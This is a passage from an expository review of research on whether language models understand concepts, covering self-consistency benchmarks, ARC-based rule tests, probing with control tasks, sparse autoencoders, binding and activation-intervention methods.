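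A mismatch may not show that the model misunderstood the concept. The question it wrote may be ambiguous, or it may have made an unrelated arithmetic slip. The grading prompt also requires both the answer and its reasoning to be completely correct, so a strict grader could reject a right answer for a loose explanation. Ejaz and colleagues found that most of the models they tested looked for reasons to reject definitions, and sometimes invented those reasons. A model with that tendency would reject many of its own right answers whatever the concept. The spoiled answers are also unreliable, since a model might change a detail and leave the answer true. A single multiple-choice question is a poor keystone, because a model guessing among four options passes it a quarter of the time. The 31% is best read as a lower bound on how often something went wrong in the whole procedure.

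If both tests measured how settled a model's concepts are, models that did badly on one should do badly on the other. The table gives plain rates for five of the nine models.

| Model | Contradicted its own example | Grade didn't match its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |

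Across the nine models, the two published scores correlate at about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative correlation, but the scores show no sign of the positive correlation that a common cause would produce. At least one of the tests must depend heavily on something else, such as how strictly a model grades.

### Consistent mistakes

Mancoridis studied self-consistency again, this time with Zoë Hitzig, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each of the 12 tests asks a model to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether the result has that property. For example, one test asks it to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answer the new question. Some models rewrote the question correctly but then chose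 one of the old options.

The researchers corrected each agreement rate C for the rate p expected by chance, using (C − p) / (1 − p). For a yes-or-no test, this equals 1 minus the doubled contradiction score of the 2025 experiment. On average, the models scored 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples of a concept, but 0.60 when they judged their own lists of examples. The researchers also repeated 200 of the tests five times. The models gave their most common answer in about 92% of runs, so random variation explains few of the contradictions.

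GPT-4o, which had contradicted a third of its own examples in the earlier experiment, came close to full agreement on several of the new tests. The concepts and prompts were different, but the change may also come from a tendency to say yes. Half the examples in the 2025 experiment were non-instances, so a model that accepted everything would have contradicted itself on those and scored no better than chance. The same model would score perfectly on a test where the consistent answer is "yes, it has the property". Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated self-consistency from this bias.

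They then looked at whether consistent models are safer to rely on. They used a collection of realistic medical cases in which earlier models had made errors that physicians confirmed, and measured how often each of the ten models repeated them. Their statistical model takes the form

log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ − 1.73 A + 1.12 C

where A is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the same concept and C is its self-consistency. The positive sign of the last term means that more consistent models repeated more mistakes. If a model with a consistency of 0.5 repeated half the mistakes, a model with the same accuracy and a consistency of 0.8 would be expected to repeat about 58%.

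The effect is modest and the evidence for it is thin. The 440 data points come from only ten models, and allowing for that more than doubled the uncertainty (p = 0.036). Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not noticeably go with more repeated mistakes. The relationship was also much weaker without one test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges that reasoning. In the medical cases, a typical mistake was broadly correct advice that left out a safety warning or a follow-up step. A model that approves incomplete reasoning may well give incomplete advice, which could explain much of the result even if consistency in general does no harm.

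A model can apply a concept consistently and still apply it incorrectly. Suppose it applies the concept wrongly in 10% of cases when it writes and in 10% when it judges. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model contradicts itself in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If both come from the same misconception, they fall on the same cases and the model never contradicts itself, although it is no more accurate. A contradiction does show that one of the two answers is wrong, so a model that applied a concept perfectly would also be consistent. For anyone who relies on a model to check its own work, a shared misconception is worse than independent errors because the check will never find it.

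### Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

Mancoridis and colleagues measured a gap between defining concepts and using them, but did not explain what causes it. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, attributes a similar gap to how language models are built and trained. In his leading example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both correctly explained how to compare decimals by lining up the points and going digit by digit. But when asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, both answered that 9.11 is greater.

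Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and gives three causes. First, the list of numbers a model starts with for each token averages over everything the token has meant in the training text. When he had LLaMA2-7B-chat continue "9.11 is a", it produced words associated with the attacks of 11 September 2001, such as "day" and "tragedy". For "9.9 is a", it produced "number" and "decimal". Second, feed-forward blocks cannot multiply exactly, so training fills them with memorized questions and results. Third, training treats explanations and calculations alike, as text to predict, so nothing in it makes the explanation guide the calculation.

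The last of these is the most plausible, and it fits the idea that a model stores a definition as one association and has separate patterns for using the word. The argument that exact calculation is impossible is weaker. A model can answer 43 × 78 by scoring the right digits above any others, without a formula that is exact for every pair of numbers. Zhang also claims that attention can't add anything new to the result because it only averages the lists it reads. In a transformer, attention first multiplies each list by learned weights, so its output needn't be an average of the originals.

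Zhang found that in LLaMA-2-7B, the activations at the point of the answer grew steadily more similar to the final ones, with similarity rising from about 0.07 in the early layers to 0.48 in the late ones. He takes this as evidence that the model refines a remembered pattern, but a model that calculated the answer in stages might show the same gradual rise, so his measurements don't decide between the two explanations either.

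In Zhang's own example, Claude Sonnet 4 explained how to compare decimals using 9.9 and 9.11, and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater. So the model could carry out the comparison when it wrote the steps down. Zhang excludes models that use written reasoning or outside tools from his claim because he thinks these work around the problem instead of solving it. But we don't say that a person fails to understand long multiplication because she needs paper for it. If writing the steps counts as applying the procedure, the model failed to use a method it had available, which is a less serious failing than being unable to use it.

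### Five uses of one rule

There seems to be no published rerun of the 32-concept benchmark on 2026 models. The closest is a test with coloured grids in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). The test builds on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a solver looks at a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. These rules are not word meanings, but they suit the question well because a short program can decide whether any pair of grids follows the rule, without experts having to vote on the answer.

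For each of 400 puzzles, the researchers tested five further uses of the rule, each in a fresh conversation:

- Definition: write a program that carries out the rule.
- Classification: say which of five pairs follow it.
- Generation: make up a new pair that follows it.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks it.
- Inversion: work back from a second grid to a possible first one.

The pairs that break the rule are close to correct ones. Some have one patch in the wrong colour, and others contain wrong answers that people gave in an earlier experiment.

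On the ordinary puzzle, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved between 84% and 89%, MiniMax M2.5 solved 72.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4%. The models succeeded at all five uses on between 21% and 58% of puzzles, and each model's rate was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary score. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 produced the right grid and then failed at all five uses.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 90% chance of success at each of five uses would succeed at all five 59% of the time. Classification is also strict, since one wrong judgement out of five counts as a failure, so a model that judged 95% of pairs correctly would pass about 77% of the time. For this reason, Beger and colleagues report the figure expected from independent successes next to each score. They also looked at puzzles where a model had written a correct program, and found that the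 model often contradicted its own program when it used the rule. This is the closest the 2026 evidence comes to the original potemkin, and it is better controlled, because a program that gives the right output on hundreds of grids is a stricter keystone than a definition in words.

GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. It passed another 81 in only one of the two runs. A fixed interpretation, right or wrong, can't explain this result. The model behaves more like a person who knows a rule but applies it carelessly, though a person would presumably slip less often on puzzles this simple.

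On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, the models succeeded at all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time. The new puzzles are probably harder than the old ones, but the models had also very likely trained on the old ones. Again there is no human baseline for the five uses. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, but they didn't test anyone on the other uses. They also ran most of the models with little reasoning effort to save money, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

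### Judging when someone has broken a rule

All of these experiments start from a statement of the concept. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, didn't ask for one. They gave people and models short stories and asked how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs in order to stop noisy animals from disturbing its customers. There are four versions:

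| Who comes in | Does it break the wording? | Does it defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind customer with a quiet guide dog | Yes | No |
| A customer with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| A customer with no animal | No | No |

People consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging whether someone has broken it, so their judgements don't fit a definition based on either one alone. Models that had only memorised published results should do well on stories from earlier research and badly on new ones. To test this, Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories after four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had finished training, and compared the models' answers with those of 115 people.

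Wording and purpose both affected all four models' judgements, in the new stories as well as the old. People gave slightly less weight to wording in the new stories, and so did every model, although the researchers had expected the same pattern in both sets. For people, the difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Nobody had published it, so the models can't have copied it.

This rules out recall of particular stories, but a model may still lack the concept, because the new stories follow the old ones closely. In one, the restaurant still bans dogs, but the guide dog has become a service dog and the monkey a parrot. Another of the four scenarios, a ban on vehicles in a park, is a stock example in the philosophy of law, and a model will have processed many discussions of it. A model could have learned how people judge this kind of story, which is more than recall, without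 being able to apply a tax rule or the rules of a card game.

Four smaller models released later, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. The researchers varied the instructions and reversed the answer scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree". A model that merely favoured high numbers for dogs in restaurants would have failed on the reversed scale. The models' average judgements still correlated with people's, with a median correlation of about 0.91 and a low of 0.775. The new stories were online by then and the models may have trained on them, so this part of the study tests whether the pattern is robust to these changes, not whether it appears with stories the models haven't seen.

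The results on time pressure are harder to interpret. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds, and more on its wording when they must wait fifteen. The models produced a single token either way, so a sentence about time limits did not change how much time they had. Nunes and colleagues reasoned that the sentence should not affect the answers of a model that had the concept, whereas the answers of a model that had memorised the research would change as people's do. The sentence did not affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The answers of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed partly as people's do, and those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people's throughout. The answers of GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 also changed, but not in the way people's do.

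The researchers treat ignoring the sentence as a sign of mastery, and a model reacting in its own way as evidence against memorisation. Only a human-like reaction counts in favour of memorisation, and they discount it somewhat because it varied with the wording of the instructions. A test with so few ways to fail can't add much support. Treating a human-like reaction as a sign of memorisation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, which treats agreement with people as the sign of competence.

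In the last experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied how much five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering. For three of the five, the amount of reasoning made no detectable difference, and wording and purpose mattered at every level. They take this to mean that the models apply the concept fluently, as people do, without having to work it out, though a well-learned habit would produce the same results.

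They also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It tended to rely on the wording of the rule, even in cases like the monkey, where only the purpose was at issue, and it seldom mentioned purpose. Yet purpose clearly affected the models' verdicts. The models were following a standard that they rarely stated, which is the reverse of GPT-4o's failure to follow a rhyme scheme it could state.

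## Looking for a definition's parts in a model's activations

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If a model applies "bachelor" by checking a definition, some of those numbers should represent "unmarried" and "man" when it processes the word.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To train one for "unmarried", a researcher would run a language model on a few thousand sentences about people, save the activations h at the word for each person, and label each person as unmarried or not. The simplest probe computes

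P(unmarried) = σ(a·h + b)

where a is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model alone. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. If it gets 95% of them right, the activations contain enough information for a simple formula to work out who is unmarried.

But the activations at "bachelor" also identify the word, so the probe may only have memorized that "bachelor" and "spinster" get one label and "husband" and "wife" get the other. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the same risk with grammar. A probe could memorize that "walk" is a verb without using its role in the sentence.

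Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its selectivity. They tried this on ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer, with 45 parts of speech:

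| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real labels, but the large network could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% is little evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

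*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of models, still presents selectivity as the standard check, though it has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through its prompt, and this method scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it look unselective. The paper questions whether such a score comes from the probe alone, since the probe needs activations that identify the word. When selectivity is low, then, the probe's accuracy can't show whether the real property is present or missing.

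For "unmarried", a researcher could avoid much of the problem by testing the probe on words it was not trained on, because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a probe can't beat chance on random labels for such words. If a probe trained on "spinster", "widow", "husband" and "wife" then classified "bachelor" correctly, it would have detected something the words share.

Newer controls test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it reach the right answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat this control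 by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for "unmarried" would use only the name "Tom", in some stories where he is married and some where he isn't, so that recognising the name wouldn't help.

### Properties that occur together

Even a selective probe may track a different property from the one it is meant to detect. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) notes that every concept in its data that is an animal can also breathe and grow. A probe for any one of these properties would give the same results as a probe for the others, however well or badly the model handles each one.

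*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that deleting the direction that represents a feature may not stop a probe from recovering that feature. In its example, a model uses the verb "walk" 30% of the time, always in the plural ("the kids walk"), and "go" 70% of the time, always in the singular ("the kid goes"). One direction in the model's activations represents number and another represents which verb it is. If a researcher deletes the number direction, a probe can still work out the number from the verb, because the verb direction carries all 0.88 bits of information about number.

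Stories about unmarried men may often mention that they live alone. A probe for "unmarried" trained on such stories could instead be detecting whether a man lives alone. A researcher can check this by testing the probe on stories about a husband who works abroad and lives alone, and about an unmarried man who lives with his parents.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find, but sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into features, work without labels. Researchers built them because single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model uses overlapping directions to represent more features than there are numbers in each list of activations.

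The autoencoder takes a list of activations x and rebuilds it as a sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each dⱼ is a direction, each zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. A layer of weights followed by a non-linear function computes the strengths from x. Training looks for weights and directions that make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

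The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions instead limit how many features can be active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers in each list of activations.

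The penalty can make the parts of a definition hard to find. Suppose x has two numbers and the autoencoder has a feature for "unmarried" with direction (1, 0), one for "man" with direction (0, 1), and one for "bachelor" with direction (0.6, 0.8). At the word "bachelor", x is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this exactly as 3 × "unmarried" plus 4 × "man", with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × "bachelor", with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second because its penalty is lower, so the researcher would find one feature for the whole word and no sign of its parts, even if x contains them.

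Features start as numbered directions without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To test the labels, Korznikov and colleagues gave each one to a second copy of the labelling model, along with 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that didn't, and counted how many texts it sorted correctly. A label based only on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also scored its labels on randomly chosen pieces of text.

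### Readable features from random networks

A feature's label can score well even when the language model has not learned the thing the label describes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, yet autoencoders trained on their activations often produced features whose labels scored about as well as those from the trained models. The results for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, and differed more clearly in the smallest.

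Features from a random network can get good label scores because the network still turns each token into its own consistent list of numbers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only at "bachelor", and "the word bachelor" is an accurate label for it. When Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random list each time it appeared, the label scores fell almost to chance. In the trained models, features in later layers were active across a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks most were active for only one token or a few. The label scores did not measure this difference. A feature that is active for "bachelor", "single" and "never married" is therefore better evidence of a represented property than an equally well-labeled feature that is active for only one word.

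Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features. They made artificial activations by adding together directions from a known set of 3,200, about 20 at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders missed the rare directions, and a feature for "unmarried" might well be rare.

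On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted versions had nearly the same label score, 0.87 against 0.90. But their directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning, so the comparison is a little less damaging to autoencoders than it looks. When the researchers fixed the directions, one type of autoencoder reproduced 58% of the variation instead of 85%. They present the results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against autoencoders.

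Training an autoencoder again from a different random start can also produce different features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features reappeared when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dispute over what this instability means, because the regions that the features cover stay similar even when the features change. According to Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the stable features account for most of the reproduction of the activations, and the unstable ones mostly track surface details such as particular word forms. The unstable features fall within regions that reappear. The features of two autoencoders might thus both capture information about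 marriage and sex in the activations at "bachelor", but divide it up differently.

### "Bachelor" as a sum of features

An autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding features, which could suggest that a word's meaning is also a sum of features. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and examines it at length, but doesn't accept it. On this view, "bachelor" would be some amount of "unmarried" plus some amount of "man".

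The view resembles the classical theory of concepts, except that parts can contribute by degree. This might explain why philosophers have found so few definitions made of all-or-nothing parts. The view also gives a simple account of how context changes a word's meaning. In a sentence about a toy lion, the model could remove "ferocious" from the activations at "lion" and add "cuddly". In a sentence about a bachelor's degree, it could remove "unmarried".

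One argument claims that the view must be true, because the features add up to the activations and so must be their parts. Grindrod replies that if someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, they could rebuild many words from the same columns, but the columns wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings. Likewise, adding up the features reproduces the activations, but this doesn't settle whether the features are units of meaning.

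Grindrod then looks at actual features. In a small one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, four features were noticeably active at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest was for "grow" and its other forms. The other three were for words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs connected with the body. Almost all of the meaning is in the first feature, so this is much like defining "growing" as "growing". Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. A random sample of features from Gemma-2-2B included ones for salt, air conditioning systems and video compression standards, which are not the kind of basic vocabulary from which other meanings could be built.

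Larger autoencoders make a definition's parts even harder to find. An autoencoder with features for red, blue, green, circle and square may, if made larger, instead learn a feature for each of the six combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square", because training penalizes one active feature less than two. The same happened to "bachelor" in the example with two numbers. A related problem is absorption, in which an autoencoder that has a feature for the name "Lily" learns "women's names except Lily" instead of "women's names". A feature for "man" could likewise fail to activate at "bachelor", so its inactivity there wouldn't show that the model had failed to connect bachelors with men.

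Grindrod mentions a type of autoencoder designed to keep some features general, but its most general features included forms of the verb "to be" and database terms. None of this conclusively refutes the view, because better methods may still find more suitable parts.

The parts found in activations come in degrees, which are also hard to interpret. Grindrod asks what it would mean for "king" to contain only half as much of "royal", and the same question applies to "unmarried". *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible answer. Liu and Gao's team agree that the link between features and human concepts lacks a theory, and they derive one in which activations are approximately a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept's possible values, given the text so far. A weaker "unmarried" could then mean that the text leaves a person's marital status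 less certain. However, the derivation assumes that the text almost completely determines which concepts apply, which leaves little uncertainty for degrees to represent.

### Meaning as a place among other words

Grindrod defends holism, the view that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. He argues that the important relation in a language model is nearness.

Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore objected that nearness depends on the space one chooses, since two words could be close in one model and far apart in another. Grindrod and his coauthors reply that meaning depends on a network of words, with stronger links between words that are more alike, rather than on the words' exact positions. On their view, two models give a word the same meaning to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

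He thinks features fit this picture because they too lie closer together when their meanings are similar. They can be members of the network at the same level as words. One difficulty he admits is that there is always a third direction between any two, so the network could have infinitely many members. He answers that most of these directions don't mean anything. For example, there is a feature for Helen Keller close to one for Jane Goodall, but we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature between them.

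Holism is a better fit than the feature composition view for the features researchers have found, but nearness alone doesn't supply a definition. Grindrod describes the links in his network as having no direction, so "bachelor" is exactly as close to "man" as "man" is to "bachelor". But we can infer that a bachelor is a man, not that a man is a bachelor. A holist could add relations such as "implies" and "excludes", which would bring holism close to the inferential-role theory. The missing direction is less of a problem for Grindrod because he claims only to describe the picture of meaning that language models suggest, not to show that it is right.

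### The parts without the whole

Suppose a researcher overcomes all these problems and finds reliable features for "unmarried", "man" and "woman". She runs a model on two sentences:

- An unmarried man met a woman.
- An unmarried woman met a man.

All three features are active somewhere in both sentences. If she adds up the activations over each sentence, she gets the same total, "unmarried" + "man" + "woman", so no probe could tell the two totals apart. But only the first sentence describes a bachelor. To represent the difference, a model has to solve the binding problem, which means connecting "unmarried" with the right person.

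A transformer keeps a separate list for each token, so attention could carry "unmarried" to the position of "man" in the first sentence and to "woman" in the second. But if the researcher gives a probe the lists for every token, the probe itself may match the adjectives to the nouns. Tsvetkov makes this point in a draft paper, *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, about a wider claim by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers holds that researchers could explain networks by the propositions they represent, such as that a certain chest contains a key. Probes can detect from a network's activations whether the chest contains the key, but Tsvetkov replies that the network may represent the chest and the key separately, and that the probe may combine them.

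The best evidence of binding that she discusses comes from Feng, Steinhardt and colleagues. They found that when a model processes "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos", its activations contain something like a tag for each pair:

Bob + tag 1, Peru + tag 1, Alice + tag 2, Laos + tag 2

A probe can use these tags to recover who lives where. Tsvetkov calls this associative binding, because the items stay separate and only share a label. She thinks a proposition requires structural binding, in which the model joins the parts into one representation, and she finds no evidence of that so far. She also points out that the tags don't record the relation, so "Bob" and "Peru" would share a tag whether Bob lived in Peru or was born there.

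For "bachelor", associative binding may be enough. The definition requires only that "unmarried" and "man" be true of the same person, and a shared tag can record that. In the sentence about the unmarried woman, "unmarried" and "woman" would share one tag and "man" would have another. A database likewise stores facts about a customer in separate tables, and a customer number is enough to keep each customer's facts together. Relations such as "ancestor" are harder, because a tag shared by Ana and Bob wouldn't show which of them was the ancestor. In either case, the tags amount to composition only if later layers use them to reach an answer, which a probe can't establish.

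Behavioural tests can also show when binding fails. Misra and colleagues gave 22 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J, pairs of statements such as "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." A model should assign a higher probability to the claim that a wug can fly than to the claim that a dax can. Many of the models did well when the text mentioned only one animal, but their accuracy fell sharply when it mentioned two. Some of the larger models picked the wrong animal more often than the right one when the penguin came last. They had the parts available but attached the property to the animal mentioned last. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistake.

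### Comparing answers with activations

Linguists distinguish competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) attributes to Noam Chomsky a version in which competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language and performance is how she uses it under real conditions. A tired person can make a grammatical mistake and still know the grammar. If models are similar, a probe might find knowledge that their answers don't show.

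He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, looked for such a difference in Llama 2 (7 billion weights), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen (7 billion), with and without chat training. They used minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one word and of which only one is acceptable. Some pairs tested form, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Others tested meaning, such as "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks". The researchers tested each model in three ways:

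- They asked it a question, such as which of two sentences is better English.
- They compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.
- They trained a probe to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, using the activations at the last token.

The probes scored highest and the questions lowest, for both form and meaning. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the models' answers 56.1%, not much better than guessing. Every method gave higher scores for form than for meaning, and the probes' scores for meaning peaked in later layers than their scores for form. Chat training improved the answers about form but not those about meaning, and it hardly changed the probes' scores. He and colleagues conclude that models are more competent than their answers show, and more competent in form than in meaning.

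The first conclusion holds only if a probe's score measures the model's own competence. The probe trained on thousands of labelled sentences, while the models got only a question. Some of the models had no chat training, so they may have failed to answer "1" or "2" for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one test can't prove that a capacity is present or absent, which applies to the probes as well as the questions.

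He and colleagues did include a control. They gave each sentence a fixed random list of numbers in place of its activations, trained a probe on those, and corrected the real score:

corrected score = real score × (1 + (0.5 − random score) / 0.5)

If the real score is 0.90 and the random score is 0.60, the adjusted score is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. But the random lists for two different sentences are unrelated, even if the sentences share most of their words. This control can therefore detect only a probe that recognises repeated sentences, not one that memorises labels for words, which is what Hewitt and Liang designed their control to detect.

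The gap between form and meaning could also have another explanation. The grammatical pairs come from a limited number of patterns, and agreement works the same way for mice and waiters. The pairs about meaning come from Misra and colleagues, whose collection covers 3,645 properties, from flying to having stripes. To do well on these, a simple probe needs something like a general marker of truth in the activations. A model might store thousands of facts about helmets and zebras without such a marker, and the probe would understate its competence. But scores were also higher for form when the researchers used no probe, so the probe's difficulties can't explain the whole gap.

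He and colleagues found that models that scored better on form in a language also scored better on meaning in that language. They suggest that models may depend on form to represent meaning. A simpler explanation is that more training text in a language would improve both. The study covered only English, Chinese and German. The researchers acknowledge that the models were small and that the German results were poor, possibly because of very long sentences.

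*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines competence more strictly, as the knowledge a speaker uses to do a task, so that her performance depends only on the relevant properties. A probe's score of 97% doesn't by itself measure competence in this sense, because the activations may contain the information that "mice" needs "are" without the model using it to choose the verb. Only an intervention on the activations can show whether the model uses it.

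## Changing activations to see whether a represented concept does any work

A pattern that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does, just as a fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank but moving its needle to "empty" doesn't stop the car. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows a common philosophical usage in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. By that standard, a readable pattern that affects nothing isn't a representation.

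Suppose a model stores three numbers about Tom. The first is 1 if he is unmarried, the second is 1 if he is a man, and the third is 1 if the text used the word "bachelor". For "Tom is a bachelor" the numbers are (1, 1, 1), and for "Tom is a husband" they are (0, 1, 0). To answer "Does Tom have a wife?", a later layer computes 3 − 6 × (the third number) and answers "yes" if the result is positive. It gets −3 for the bachelor and 3 for the husband, so it answers correctly both times.

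A probe could read Tom's marital status perfectly from the first number. Yet the answer stays "no" when that number is changed from 1 to 0, but becomes "yes" when the third number is changed. This model answers from the word and ignores whether Tom is married. If the text said "Tom is an unmarried man", the numbers would be (1, 1, 0) and the model would answer that he has a wife.

### Ablation, patching and steering

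Researchers have three common ways to change activations and watch the output:

- Ablation removes information. To remove a direction a (a list of numbers with length 1), researchers replace the activations h with h − (a·h)a. A formula that reads only along a then finds nothing.
- Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. A researcher could save the activations at "husband" and put them in at "bachelor", in the same layer.
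- Steering adds a direction d to the activations, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength.

Each of these interventions can mislead. Ablation may leave the model with activations unlike any it normally computes, so a wrong answer afterwards might only reflect the damage. It can also miss a second copy of the information. Patching uses activations the model computed itself, but replacing the whole list of them swaps everything that differs between the two words, including their spelling. Pushing activations hard enough along almost any direction may change an answer, even if the model never normally uses that direction.

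Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a form of patching, because it puts a saved activation back into a damaged run. Steering has shown most directly that a model may not use information that can be read from its activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a probe can be highly accurate even when steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

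### Four tests for concepts, from 2022

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) was an early attempt to run such tests on concepts. It used image networks rather than language models, but its invented classes had definitions much like that of "brask". Each of the 18 classes combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a type of edge (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, was a picture of clean-edged ovals in a horizontal row.

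The requirements came from Fodor's 1998 book. He held that concepts act as mental causes and effects, that things in the world fall under them, that they are parts of thoughts and of one another, that people learn many of them, and that different people share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out the learning requirement, which few people doubt neural networks meet, and made four tests from the rest.

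They tested five networks, three of them pretrained on large image datasets. Linear classifiers trained on each network's output predicted the class and detected its parts.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to things | The class name follows the visible properties | About 98% correct |
| A concept is the same in different cases | A detector for "vertical" works on classes it wasn't trained on | About 75% correct after training on one class per property, better after more |
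| Concepts are parts of other concepts | Removing layout leaves shape and edge readable | Largely passed |
| Concepts are causes | Removing layout stops the classifier telling layouts apart | All five networks failed |

The first result held up fairly well in a harder version. When 99% of the training pictures in each class had the same colour, the three pretrained networks still classified about 75% of pictures correctly after the colours changed, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

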